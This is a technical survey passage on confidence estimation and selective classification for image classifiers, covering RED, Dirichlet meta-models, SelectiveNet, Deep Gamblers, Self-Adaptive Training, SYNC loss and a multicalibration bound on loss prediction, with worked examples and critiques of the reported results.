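ConfidNet and Introspection-Net both discard the MSP and learn a new score from nothing. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, keep it and learn only a correction. Their detector, RED, works with the residual

r = c − MSP

where c is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A correct prediction made at 0.9 has a residual of 0.1, and a wrong one made at 0.9 has a residual of −0.9. RED estimates the residual of a new prediction and adds it to the MSP.

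The estimate comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for a new case from the values of similar known cases. It also reports a variance, which is large when no known case is similar. Its two formulas are

correction = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹r

variance = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

In the first formula, **r** is the list of known residuals, K holds the similarities among the known cases, k holds the similarities between the new case x and each known case, and s² is the variance of the noise in the residuals. RED calculates similarity by adding a comparison of the raw inputs to a comparison of the softmax outputs.

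With a single known case, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose that case is an error with a residual of −0.9, every case has a similarity of 0.1 with itself, and s² is also 0.1. If a new prediction has an MSP of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.08 with the known error, the correction is 0.08 / 0.2 × (−0.9) = −0.36. The prediction's score falls to 0.54, with a variance of 0.068. If the similarity were 0, the score would stay at 0.9 and the variance at 0.1.

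RED falls back on the MSP when both the input and its softmax output are unlike those it was trained on. If only the input is unfamiliar, RED still applies the part of its correction based on outputs, so the fallback only partly protects against unfamiliar inputs.

Qiu and Miikkulainen compared eight scores on 125 public data sets, with ten runs on each. By AUROC, RED had the best average rank (1.65), followed by the MSP (2.80). Introspection-Net (5.71) and ConfidNet (5.97) ranked well below the MSP, which they were meant to replace. A Gaussian process without RED's other parts ranked 6.24, which suggests that much of RED's success comes from starting with the MSP. RED was significantly better than the MSP alone on 61 data sets and significantly worse on one, with no clear difference on 60.

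RED also had the highest average precision, a measure closely related to the AUPR, on three larger image classifiers. For a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, RED scored 49.9%, the MSP 47.1%, ConfidNet 45.8% and Introspection-Net 42.1%. All the learned detectors took the logits as input in this test, so ConfidNet ran without the features or the second encoder it was designed to use. On CIFAR-100, entropy scored within half a percentage point of RED.

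### A Dirichlet model on several layers

*Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (Shen, Bu and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that takes features from up to four layers of the frozen classifier as input. A small linear module compresses each layer's features, and a final one combines them into K positive numbers, α₁ to α_K. These define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of label probabilities is.

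The average probability of label c is α_c/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the α values. A larger α₀ indicates less uncertainty about that probability. With two labels, α values of 8 and 2 and of 80 and 20 both give the first label an average probability of 0.8, but the standard deviation of that probability is 0.12 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. An ambiguous photograph should produce a large α₀ divided fairly evenly between the labels, and an unfamiliar photograph should produce a small α₀.

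For an example with true label y, training maximizes

ψ(α_y) − ψ(α₀) − λ · KL

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The first two terms therefore reward a large share for the true label. KL measures the distance from a Dirichlet distribution with every α equal to one, so the last term discourages the model from being more certain than the examples justify, and λ sets its strength.

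The detector learns from the classifier's own training data. Shen and colleagues found that the usual practice of stopping training when the validation loss begins to rise didn't give the best uncertainty scores. They instead stop when the detection measure, such as AUROC on validation data, peaks.

The method detects unfamiliar inputs well. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, α₀ separated CIFAR-10 test images from images of house numbers almost perfectly, while the MSP reached an AUROC of 0.863. The results for detecting misclassifications are mixed. The method's AUROC was higher than the MSP's on MNIST (0.974 versus 0.967) and CIFAR-10 (0.922 versus 0.921), but lower on CIFAR-100 (0.858 versus 0.868). Its AUPR was higher on all three datasets.

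The gains in this comparison are also hard to interpret because the Dirichlet model produces its own labels, and the test measured how well it detected errors in those labels rather than in the classifier's. A model that makes more errors gets a higher AUPR even from a random score. To follow the recipe strictly, an engineer would score the classifier's label by its share α_c/α₀ and ignore the Dirichlet model's label.

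| Detector | Reads | Learns to predict | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | Features, later the image through its own encoder | Probability of the true class | The classifier's training data |
| Introspection-Net | Logits | Right or wrong | Ordinary, altered and foreign images |
| RED | Input values and probabilities | Gap between right or wrong and the MSP | Training and validation data |
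| Whitebox meta-model | Outputs of probes on every layer | Right or wrong | Held-out data |
| Dirichlet meta-model | Features from up to four layers | A distribution over label probabilities | The classifier's training data |

### Why the classifier's training data mislead

A separate detector avoids learning labels and confidence with the same weights, but it has its own biases, beginning with those from its training examples.

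The VGG16 that Corbière and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 labelled 95.6% of its training images correctly but only 66.0% of its validation images. A detector trained on those training images learns from a set with about 4% errors but is used where the error rate is about 34%, so its confidence scores will usually be too high. Recalibration on held-out data can correct this, but it can't fix scores that rank the images in the wrong order.

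Training the detector on the classifier's own training images can worsen its ranking of images by risk of error, because the classifier has already adapted its features to those images. The classifier would have misclassified many of them if it had not been trained on them, but training has moved their features to the correct side of the decision boundary, so the detector learns that such images are safe. The remaining errors may also be unusual, such as mislabelled images, and a detector trained on them may fail to detect ordinary confusions between classes.

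A classifier that fits its training data perfectly leaves no errors for RED to learn from, which Qiu and Miikkulainen name as the method's main limitation. Every residual is then 1 − MSP, so RED learns to raise all scores towards one, which shrinks the differences that the original ranking depended on.

Held-out data avoid these distortions but contain fewer examples. Whether training the detector on them helps depends on how many classifier errors they contain. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, and a held-out tenth would contain about 1,700 errors, nearly as many as the 2,000 or so among the rest. ConfidNet did slightly better when trained on the held-out images. On MNIST, where the classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both parts, a tenth of the 60,000 images contains fewer than 180 errors. Training on the held-out images lowered ConfidNet's AUPR below that of the plain MSP, and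 the same happened on SVHN.

The whitebox meta-model also learns from held-out data. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, it had a lower AUROC than the MSP on all three data sets, with the largest gap on CIFAR-100 (0.803 against 0.868).

### A thousand held-out cases contain thirty errors

Suppose a hospital sets aside 1,000 labelled scans for a classifier that is 97% accurate. The classifier gets about 30 of them wrong, though chance alone could make the number 20 or 40.

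If the classifier is right 97% of the time, a detector that always answers "correct" is too, which makes accuracy useless for judging the detector. An engineer can balance the two groups by giving each error as much weight as 32 correct predictions, but the detector still has only 30 errors to learn from, and any unusual ones also count 32 times as much.

A detector that reads 512 features can fit patterns that arise by chance. If all 512 were irrelevant, about 26 would still pass a statistical test at the usual 5% level. The risk is greater when the detector combines features. Even if they were all pure noise, a linear detector could usually separate the 30 errors from the 970 correct predictions without a mistake, but nothing it learned would apply to new scans.

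The engineer also needs errors to test the detector. An 80/20 split of the 30 errors leaves 24 for training and 6 for testing. Each test error then accounts for a sixth of the AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top lowers the AUROC by 0.17. Even if the engineer tested on all 30, the drop would be 0.033. ConfidNet's gain over the MSP on CIFAR-10 was 0.009, so the hospital couldn't tell whether a detector with a similar gain was helping.

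The hospital would need about 33,000 labelled scans to collect 1,000 errors at this accuracy, and 100,000 at 99% accuracy. Finding each error takes more labelled scans as the classifier improves.

### When more data do not help

Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, tested whether a large data set solves the problem, using ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. They froze a vision transformer that was 83.9% accurate, copied it, put a linear layer on the copy and trained the whole copy to detect the original's errors. The table shows the results on 50,000 new images for four training losses. Focal loss is a version of cross-entropy that gives hard examples more weight.

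| Training loss | AUROC | Correct predictions accepted | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.516 | 99.99% | 0.02% |
| Focal loss | 0.524 | 99.15% | 1.35% |
| ConfidNet's squared loss | 0.601 | 99.73% | 0.00% |
| Steep slope loss | 0.737 | 87.52% | 38.27% |

With the first three losses, the detectors accepted nearly all of the classifier's errors. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the large majority of correct predictions and the difficulty of the images. The imbalance can't fully explain the failure, because it mainly raises all the scores and need not change their order. AUROC depends only on that order, and the AUROCs are also poor. Reusing the classifier's training images may also have contributed, and Luo and colleagues describe the failure as overfitting.

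ConfidNet's loss flagged no errors on ImageNet, partly because of the threshold. With this loss, the study flags a prediction only if its score is below 1/K, which is 0.001 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The same rule flagged no errors on CIFAR-10 either, although ConfidNet's AUROC there was 0.92.

Luo and colleagues' steep slope loss limits how much any one example can add to the loss, with separate limits for correct predictions and errors. With their settings for the vision transformer, a correct prediction adds at most about 2.4 and an error at most about 20. A missed error therefore adds much more to the loss than a false alarm, so the detector flags more errors but also more correct predictions. On the 50,000 test images, it caught about 3,100 of 8,050 errors but also flagged about 5,200 correct predictions. The two limits are additional settings to tune.

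Luo and colleagues did not include the MSP in their ImageNet comparison, so their results there don't show whether the improved detector beats a score that requires no extra training. On CIFAR-10, the steep slope loss gave an AUROC of 0.922, close to the MSP's 0.915.

### Getting more errors, or needing fewer

Setting aside more data for the detector leaves less for the classifier, which may become less accurate. An engineer can instead train five classifiers, each on a different four fifths of the data, and collect each one's errors on the remaining fifth. Every example is then tested on a classifier that was not trained on it. However, this requires five training runs, and the five classifiers may not make the same errors as the frozen one.

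Manufactured errors are easier to obtain than natural ones. Corbière and colleagues proposed producing them by heavily distorting images, and Aigrain and Detyniecki's black squares are an early example. But the detector may learn to recognise the distortion instead of the error. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* uses a curriculum, a planned sequence of training examples, to keep its monitor from fitting only one kind of failure. Training on varied failures lowers this risk, but an engineer still needs some natural errors to test whether the detector works on them.

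The alternative is to use a detector that needs less data. A detector that reads ten logits can fit far fewer chance patterns than one that reads 512 features, though it can't separate two inputs with the same logits. RED reduces the need for data further by starting from the MSP, and Qiu and Miikkulainen found that its advantage over the MSP was greatest when there were few errors or the classifier was very accurate. A shortage of data doesn't explain all the failures of the other detectors, though, since ConfidNet ranked worse on the larger data sets in the same experiments.

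Even with more training data and better targets, a detector network can still be wrong with high confidence. ConfidNet and Introspection-Net return a score for any input, including random noise, without indicating whether the input resembles their training data. RED's variance gives an indication of this. Without any further training, it separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an average precision of 86.3%, compared with 83.0% for the MSP. RED needs more computation, because an exact Gaussian process has to compare every training case with every other, and it uses an approximation to keep this manageable. The person who sets the threshold also has to interpret two numbers for each prediction.

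## Learning labels and confidence together

A detector on a frozen classifier has to work with a network trained to label every input, including those the finished system will pass to a person. In joint training, one network instead learns both to predict labels and to select which predictions to accept, so training can focus on the inputs the network will have to label.

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) compares training a classifier that can abstain to preparing for an exam that has one question on each of ten topics and requires students to answer any five. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who studies all ten. The analogy assumes that studying the hard topics doesn't help with the easy ones. In a neural network it can help, because all inputs share the same features, and SelectiveNet's design has to allow for this.

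### SelectiveNet's three heads

SelectiveNet has a shared body, which can be any standard network, and three heads. The prediction head outputs the label. The selection head outputs a number g between zero and one, and the system abstains when g is too low. The auxiliary head also predicts the label, but only during training.

Training minimizes

α · [mean(g · ℓ) / mean(g) + λ · max(0, c − mean(g))²] + (1 − α) · mean(ℓ′)

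where ℓ is the prediction head's cross-entropy loss on an example, ℓ′ is the auxiliary head's loss on the same example, and c is the target coverage. The first fraction is the average loss on accepted examples. The squared term is a penalty for accepting too few. Geifman and El-Yaniv set α to 0.5 and λ to 32.

Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0, and the target coverage is 0.75. Accepting all four gives an average loss of 0.9. Setting g to zero for the last one lowers the average to 0.2 without a penalty. Accepting only the easiest example would lower the average to 0.1, but coverage would then be 0.25 and the penalty would be 32 × 0.5² = 8.

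Even with the penalty, the network can settle too early on which examples to select. At the start of training, the body has not yet learned useful features, so which examples have the lowest loss depends partly on chance. If the network then learned only from those, it would overfit to the wrong subset. The auxiliary head prevents this because its loss counts every example equally, so the body keeps learning from the hard ones too.

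The coverage on new images can still miss the target. On CIFAR-10, a SelectiveNet trained for 75% coverage accepted 80.2% of the test images. The maximum softmax probability (MSP), with a threshold chosen on the training images, missed by more, accepting only 64.2%. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore choose the threshold on g after training, using images that need no labels. With 5,000 such images, the true coverage is within about 1.9 percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

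### Does the network specialise?

With this correction, SelectiveNet made fewer errors than an ordinary network with the MSP on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cats and dogs. At 80% coverage, its error rate was 0.86% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.05% for the ordinary network, and 0.35% on the cats and dogs, compared with 0.68%. There was no difference between the two networks on house numbers at 95% coverage.

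Geifman and El-Yaniv attribute the gain to specialisation, so they train a new network for every target coverage. They also tested each CIFAR-10 network at coverages it was not trained for. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

| Trained for | At 70% coverage | At 75% | At 80% | At 85% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.48 | 2.65 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1.47 | 2.63 |
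| 80% | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 1.42 | 2.40 |
| 85% | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.43 | 2.47 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 2.43 |

If specialisation were strong, the network trained for each coverage would have the lowest error at that coverage. This happens only at 75%. At 80% and 85%, the network trained for 90% did best, although most of these differences are within the variation between runs. The effect is clearer at the extremes, where the network trained for 70% makes more errors than the one trained for 90% at 90% coverage, and fewer at 70%. Specialisation may therefore contribute to SelectiveNet's advantage over the MSP, but it can't explain most of it.

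### Deep Gamblers: an output for keeping the stake

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, add an abstention output to the K label outputs instead of a separate head. Softmax then divides a total of one among K + 1 options, which they compare to a gambler dividing a stake among K horses and a reserve. A bet on the winning horse pays o times its value, and the reserve keeps its value. For an example with label y, the loss is

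−ln(o · p_y + p_abstain)

The engineer sets the payoff o to a constant, which must lie between 1 and K. If o is below 1, even a winning bet returns less than the reserve, so it is best to always abstain. If o is above K, an even bet across all K labels makes a profit whichever label is correct, so it is best never to abstain. Between these limits, a lower payoff leads to more abstentions.

An untrained network with ten labels and a payoff of 2 also does best by abstaining on everything, because each label has only a 10% chance of being right. Betting becomes worthwhile once a label's probability exceeds 1/o, which is 50% here. The incentive to learn therefore depends on the network making some progress first.

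With a payoff of 2 and more than two labels, the ideal reserve is 2(1 − p) when the most likely label has a probability p above one half, and the whole stake otherwise. For p = 0.7 the reserve is 0.6, and for p = 0.95 it is 0.1. An ideal network's abstention output would thus rank inputs by confidence in the same order as p, except that all inputs with p at or below one half would tie. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal reserve can be computed from the predicted probabilities without any training. In their view, the loss helps mainly by making the network learn better features.

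Unlike SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers needs only one network for all coverages, since the loss does not contain a target coverage.

### Self-Adaptive Training: targets that move

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, developed their method mainly for data with wrong labels, then adapted it to abstention. It also has an extra output, but each training example now has a target t that changes over time. The loss is

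−t · ln p_y − (1 − t) · ln p_abstain

At first t is one, so the loss is ordinary cross-entropy and abstaining does not reduce it. After a set number of epochs, each update moves t toward p_y, the network's own probability for the label, by replacing t with 0.9t + 0.1p_y at the default setting. If p_y stays at 0.2, t falls to 0.48 after ten updates, and more than half the weight in the loss is then on abstaining.

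This loss sets no minimum coverage. If the targets moved from the beginning, an untrained network's low probabilities would pull every target down, and the loss would then reward the network for abstaining on everything. The initial period of ordinary training prevents this because the network learns most examples before their targets can move. The method lets the network abstain on the examples that remain difficult, because some of them probably have wrong labels. Huang and colleagues tested the version without abstention on CIFAR-10, with random labels assigned to 40% of the training images. The moving targets ended up favouring the true label for 94.6% of the images.

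### A confidence branch that pays for hints

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, add a branch that outputs a confidence c between zero and one. During training, the network can get part of the correct answer in return for lower confidence. The probability of the correct label becomes

p′_y = c · p_y + (1 − c)

and the loss is −ln p′_y − λ ln c. At c = 1 there is no hint, and at c = 0 the hint is the whole answer. There are no hints after training, when c serves only as the confidence score.

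Suppose λ is 0.5 and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.1. Without a hint, the loss is 2.30. The best choice is c = 0.37, which raises the probability to 0.67 and reduces the total loss to 0.90, including a penalty of 0.50 for the hint. If the network already gives the correct label a probability above 0.67, any hint adds more to the loss than it removes. The ideal c therefore rises with the probability of the true class. ConfidNet is trained to estimate this same probability for a frozen classifier.

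The penalty on low confidence stops the network from taking the full answer every time, but DeVries and Taylor had to prevent three other failures:

- As training went on, c often rose to one for every example. They set a budget for the average penalty and adjust λ after every step, making hints cheaper when the network spends less than the budget and more expensive when it spends more.
- The network sometimes relied on hints instead of learning a complicated boundary between classes. They now offer hints on only half of the examples in each batch, so the network still has to learn from its mistakes on the others.
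- Large networks learned to classify every training image correctly, leaving no mistakes from which to learn low confidence. The branch then began to give low scores to easy images. Cropping, flipping and partly masking the training images keeps some of them difficult.

The budget also affects what c means. When DeVries and Taylor added more noise to a small artificial data set but kept the budget at 0.3, the lowest confidence values rose, even though the task had become harder. The scores can still rank inputs, but they are not probabilities of being correct. The original experiments mainly tested whether c could identify unfamiliar images, so they are weak evidence that it can identify ordinary errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes c as a score for both purposes.

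### Fewer errors before anyone abstains

Published comparisons seemed to show that learned abstention outputs were much better than the MSP. Huang and colleagues report these CIFAR-10 error rates, in per cent. They ran only their own method and took the other figures from earlier papers.

| Coverage | Self-Adaptive Training | Deep Gamblers | SelectiveNet | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.05 | 6.12 | 6.79 | 6.79 |
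| 95% | 3.37 | 3.49 | 4.16 | 4.55 |
| 90% | 1.93 | 2.19 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

At 95% coverage, Self-Adaptive Training has about a quarter fewer errors than the MSP, but the two scores come from different classifiers, which already differ in accuracy before either system abstains. On all 10,000 test images, the self-adaptive network makes 605 errors and the ordinary network makes 679. After each system rejects 500 images, about 320 and 432 errors remain, so the gap grows from 74 errors to about 112.

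The other 38 come from better rejections, since the self-adaptive system rejects about 285 errors and the MSP about 247. Even this difference doesn't show that the abstention output is a better score, because the new training may also have improved the self-adaptive network's own MSP, which the table does not include.

SelectiveNet's figure at full coverage doesn't help either. Geifman and El-Yaniv report the same 6.79%, with the same standard deviation, for SelectiveNet and the two methods they compare it with, so the figure probably comes from a single ordinary network rather than SelectiveNet's prediction head.

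### Keeping the network and discarding the selector

A fair test applies both scores to the same network. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues did this for all three methods in *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023). They trained each network as the method's inventors intended, then ignored its selection head or abstention output and ranked its predictions by the MSP. For networks with K + 1 outputs, they recomputed softmax over the K labels alone.

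The next table shows their percentage error rates on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All the networks are ResNet-34s, and the figures are averages over three runs. "Own" means the selection head or abstention output.

| Coverage | Ordinary network, MSP | SelectiveNet, own | SelectiveNet, MSP | Deep Gamblers, own | Deep Gamblers, MSP | Self-Adaptive, own | Self-Adaptive, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
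| 100% | 14.32 | 13.77 | 13.77 | 13.49 | 13.49 | 13.58 | 13.58 |
| 90% | 8.96 | 9.44 | 7.89 | 8.42 | 8.11 | 8.80 | 8.04 |
| 80% | 4.99 | 6.00 | 4.47 | 5.21 | 4.52 | 5.20 | 4.46 |
| 70% | 2.83 | 3.38 | 2.21 | 3.30 | 2.58 | 2.71 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Across the three methods and nine coverages from 90% down to 10%, the MSP had a lower error rate than the learned output in 26 of 27 comparisons and tied in the other. Many of the differences at low coverage are within the variation between runs, but the differences at 80% are clear. At that coverage, an ordinary network using the MSP also beat all three joint methods using their own learned outputs.

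Joint training still improved the classifiers. When every network used the MSP as its score, the self-adaptive network had an error rate of 4.46% at 80% coverage, compared with 4.99% for the ordinary one. This advantage had disappeared by 30% coverage. Feng and colleagues conclude that these methods did well because their training produced classifiers that generalise better, and that the learned selectors made the results worse. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute the benefit of their own loss to the features.

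SelectiveNet also failed at the lowest coverages. The networks trained for 20% coverage had an average error rate of 49% on the images they accepted, and those trained for 10% had an error rate of 99%, the same as guessing among 100 classes. Switching to the MSP didn't help, so the prediction head had failed. Feng and colleagues suspect that a very low target lets the network ignore most of the training examples with little penalty. The auxiliary head forces the shared body to learn from those examples, but it doesn't train the prediction head.

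The MSP also had an advantage on two collections besides ImageNet-100, one with 101 kinds of food and one with 196 car models. The table gives the self-adaptive network's error rates on both.

| Data set and network | Coverage | Own output | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food101, ResNet-34 | 80% | 7.99 | 6.57 |
| Food101, ResNet-34 | 50% | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| StanfordCars, ResNet-34 | 80% | 26.86 | 26.39 |
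| StanfordCars, ResNet-34 | 50% | 11.59 | 10.25 |
| StanfordCars, RegNetX | 50% | 8.60 | 6.43 |
| StanfordCars, ShuffleNet | 50% | 9.23 | 7.68 |

They also tested the self-adaptive networks on seven subsets of ImageNet with between 25 and 175 classes. At 70% coverage, the MSP did better on all seven.

On CIFAR-10, however, Deep Gamblers' abstention output had a lower error rate than the MSP at five of the six coverages below 100%. At 70% coverage, the error rate was 0.30% for the abstention output and 0.43% for the MSP, or about 21 and 30 errors among 7,000 accepted images. Feng and colleagues consider these differences too small for a conclusion, but the results don't fit their claim that the MSP is better on every data set and at every coverage.

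They also propose adding a small multiple of the predictions' entropy to the training loss to make the network more confident. On ImageNet-100 at 80% coverage, this lowered the self-adaptive network's error rate with the MSP from 4.46% to 3.90%. On StanfordCars, it lowered the error rate at full coverage from 37.7% to 32.5%, which means that much of the gain there comes from better labels. Their best published results combine the new loss with the MSP and therefore overstate the effect of changing the score. On the full ImageNet dataset, for example, they report only the combination, which reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from 18.1% to 16.8%.

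### What this means for separate detectors

Feng and colleagues' experiments separate the effect of joint training on the predicted labels from the quality of the learned selector. The selector's score and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) rank the same predictions from the same network, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the result. An engineer who already uses one of these networks can replace its selector with the MSP without retraining the network, after choosing a new threshold.

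Feng and colleagues' results are evidence against one way of learning confidence, not against separate estimation in general. The selectors they tested share the classifier's features and, like ConfidNet, have the weakness of learning from the classifier's own training images. The experiments did not include a detector that learns from held-out errors after the classifier is frozen, or one like RED that corrects the MSP instead of replacing it.

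They also do not rule out joint training for someone who can still choose how to train the classifier, since joint training produced slightly more accurate classifiers.

### SYNC loss: making the selector agree with softmax

Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, try to repair SelectiveNet's selection head instead of discarding it. They argue that the head learns little once nearly all training images have a low loss, because it can no longer tell which ones are difficult. They therefore add the term

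μ · (g − MSP^γ)²

to SelectiveNet's loss, so that the head's output g has to stay close to a power of the MSP. The MSP still varies among images that the network labels correctly, so it gives the head a more detailed target. The term works in both directions, since it also pulls the MSP towards g.

If g matched this target exactly on new images, it would rank them just as the MSP does, and the head would be redundant. Any improvement over the MSP must therefore come from differences between g and the target.

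Mishra and colleagues report that SYNC improves the selection head, makes the MSP unnecessary after training, and sets a new state of the art. Their ImageNet-100 results use γ = 1 and are again error rates in per cent.

| Coverage | SelectiveNet, own | SelectiveNet, MSP | SYNC, own | SYNC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.07 | 21.07 | 20.19 | 20.19 |
| 80% | 11.42 | 11.25 | 10.61 | 11.41 |
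| 50% | 5.51 | 4.51 | 3.25 | 5.60 |
| 30% | 4.62 | 2.13 | 1.69 | 3.24 |
| 10% | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

These figures support the claim that SYNC improves the selection head. At 50% coverage, the head also does much better than the MSP of the same network, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues found. But part of that gap exists because the MSP got worse. At 80% coverage and below, the MSP ranks predictions worse in the SYNC network than in SelectiveNet, even though the SYNC network labels more images correctly. The extra term may have caused this by pulling the MSP towards an imperfect head, but Mishra and colleagues didn't test that.

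The head's advantage over the MSP does not carry over to CIFAR-100. At 60% coverage, the head's error rate is 8.90% with γ = 1, compared with 5.95% for the MSP, and 12.83% with γ = 2.5, compared with 5.38%. The main comparison on this data set uses γ = 0.5 for the head and γ = 2.5 for the MSP, so its two SYNC columns describe differently trained networks. On StanfordCars, the two scores give nearly the same results at every coverage, as expected if the head has learned to copy the MSP.

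The evidence for better labels is also weak. In one table, SYNC's error rate on all CIFAR-100 test images is 21.22%, compared with 21.70% for Deep Gamblers. Another table lists Deep Gamblers at 22.39% on the same data set. The two Deep Gamblers figures therefore differ by 0.69 percentage points, more than the 0.48-point gap between the two methods in the first table.

The claim that SYNC sets a new state of the art is the weakest. Mishra and colleagues did not compare it with Self-Adaptive Training, the strongest earlier method in Feng and colleagues' assessment. Their version of Deep Gamblers also did far worse on ImageNet-100 than Feng and colleagues' version, with an error rate of 18.9% at 50% coverage, compared with 1.55%. Even the ordinary network in Feng and colleagues' experiments, using the MSP, had an error rate of 4.99% at 80% coverage, less than half of SYNC's 10.61%. The two studies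 trained their networks differently and may not have used identical images, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is so large that it is unclear whether SYNC would still help a well-trained classifier.

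## When a separate estimator can know more than the classifier

A confidence head trained with the classifier, or a detector added afterwards, is useful only if it can pick up something that the classifier's own probabilities miss. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) showed when this is possible for classifiers with two labels. A second model can predict the classifier's losses better than the classifier's own probabilities do if and only if those probabilities are systematically wrong for some group of inputs that the second model can recognise.

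### The loss that a probability implies

A two-label classifier outputs p, its probability that the label y is 1 rather than 0. A loss ℓ(y, p) is proper if the expected loss is lowest when p is the true probability. Squared loss, (y − p)², is proper, and so is cross-entropy. Absolute loss, |y − p|, is not proper because a p more extreme than the true probability can lower the expected loss. If the true probability is 0.7, an output of 0.7 has an expected absolute loss of 0.42, while an output of 1 has an expected absolute loss of 0.30.

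If p were the true probability, the expected loss would be

H(p) = p · ℓ(1, p) + (1 − p) · ℓ(0, p)

For squared loss, this equals p(1 − p). It needs no training and no labelled data, and Gollakota and colleagues use it as the baseline. A loss predictor is any model that estimates the loss on a given input, and its advantage is the amount by which it beats the baseline in squared error:

advantage = mean of (ℓ − H(p))² − mean of (ℓ − prediction)²

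### One probability, two groups

Suppose a classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.8 for every input. Half the inputs come from group A, where label 1 is always correct, and half come from group B, where it is correct 60% of the time. Label 1 is therefore correct for 80% of all inputs, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of label 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
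| Squared loss implied by an output of 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Actual expected loss at 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Loss implied by the corrected outputs, 1.0 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Actual expected loss after the correction | 0 | 0.24 |

A loss predictor that receives only the 0.8 has to predict the same loss for every input, and 0.16 is already the best such prediction. A loss predictor that can distinguish the groups predicts 0.04 for one and 0.28 for the other. Both differ from 0.16 by 0.12, so its advantage is 0.12², or 0.0144.

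An engineer could use the same knowledge to correct the probabilities to 1.0 and 0.6. The corrected probabilities imply the right loss in both groups, so the separate estimator loses its advantage. Both probabilities are above one half, so no predicted label changes and accuracy stays at 80%.

The correction greatly helps a system that can abstain. If the classifier assigns 0.8 to everyone, the system can only choose at random which predictions to accept, so at 50% coverage one accepted prediction in five is wrong. With either the loss predictor or the corrected probabilities, it accepts group A and makes no errors. A detector can therefore be useful on a frozen classifier even when its success reveals a fault that someone could fix in the probabilities themselves.

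If the true rate in group B were 0.4, correcting the output to 0.4 would also change the label there and cut the group's error rate from 60% to 40%. Someone who isn't allowed to change a validated classifier's labels would have to forgo that improvement and abstain on group B instead.

### The inequality and its proof

The fault in this example is a failure of multicalibration, a property that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a standard of fairness. It requires the probabilities to be calibrated overall and within every group in a large collection. To state it precisely, let each function c in a class C give every input a weight between −1 and 1. The multicalibration error is the largest absolute value, over all c in C, of

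mean of (y − p) · c

A weight of 1 on group A and 0 on group B, for instance, gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Now let F be the set of loss predictors that someone could train, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. For proper losses between 0 and 1, Gollakota and colleagues prove that

½ · (largest advantage in F) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage in F′)

Here C contains the function (f − H(p)) · H′(p) for every loss predictor f in F, where H′ is the slope of H. F′ is a slightly larger set that contains F and mixtures of each f with the baseline H(p).

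The proof depends on an identity that holds for every proper loss:

ℓ(y, p) = H(p) + (y − p) · H′(p)

For squared loss, the slope is 1 − 2p, and inserting y = 1 or y = 0 confirms the identity. It means that the baseline misses the actual loss by exactly (y − p) · H′(p), which is the error in the probability multiplied by a known factor. If a loss predictor differs from the baseline by δ, its advantage is therefore

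2 · mean of δ · H′(p) · (y − p) − mean of δ²

The last term can only reduce the advantage, so an advantage of α requires the mean of δ · H′(p) · (y − p) to be at least α/2. Using δ · H′(p) as the weight function then shows that the multicalibration error is at least α/2, which gives the left half of the inequality.

For the right half, suppose that some δ between −1 and 1 gives a mean of β. Adding β · δ to the baseline gives an advantage of at least 2β² − β² = β². Clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1 never moves it further from the actual loss.

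In the example, δ is −0.12 for group A and 0.12 for group B, the slope at 0.8 is −0.6, and y − p averages 0.2 for group A and −0.2 for group B. The product of these three quantities is 0.0144 in both groups, which lies between half the advantage (0.0072) and the square root of the advantage (0.12).

The two sides of the inequality are far apart, so it is more useful for showing that an advantage exists than for estimating its size. A multicalibration error of 0.1 guarantees an advantage of only 0.01. The identity gives the exact advantage of the best possible loss predictor, which is the mean of (q − p)² · H′(p)², where q is the true probability of label 1 given all of the loss predictor's inputs. Here that is 0.2² × 0.6² = 0.0144.

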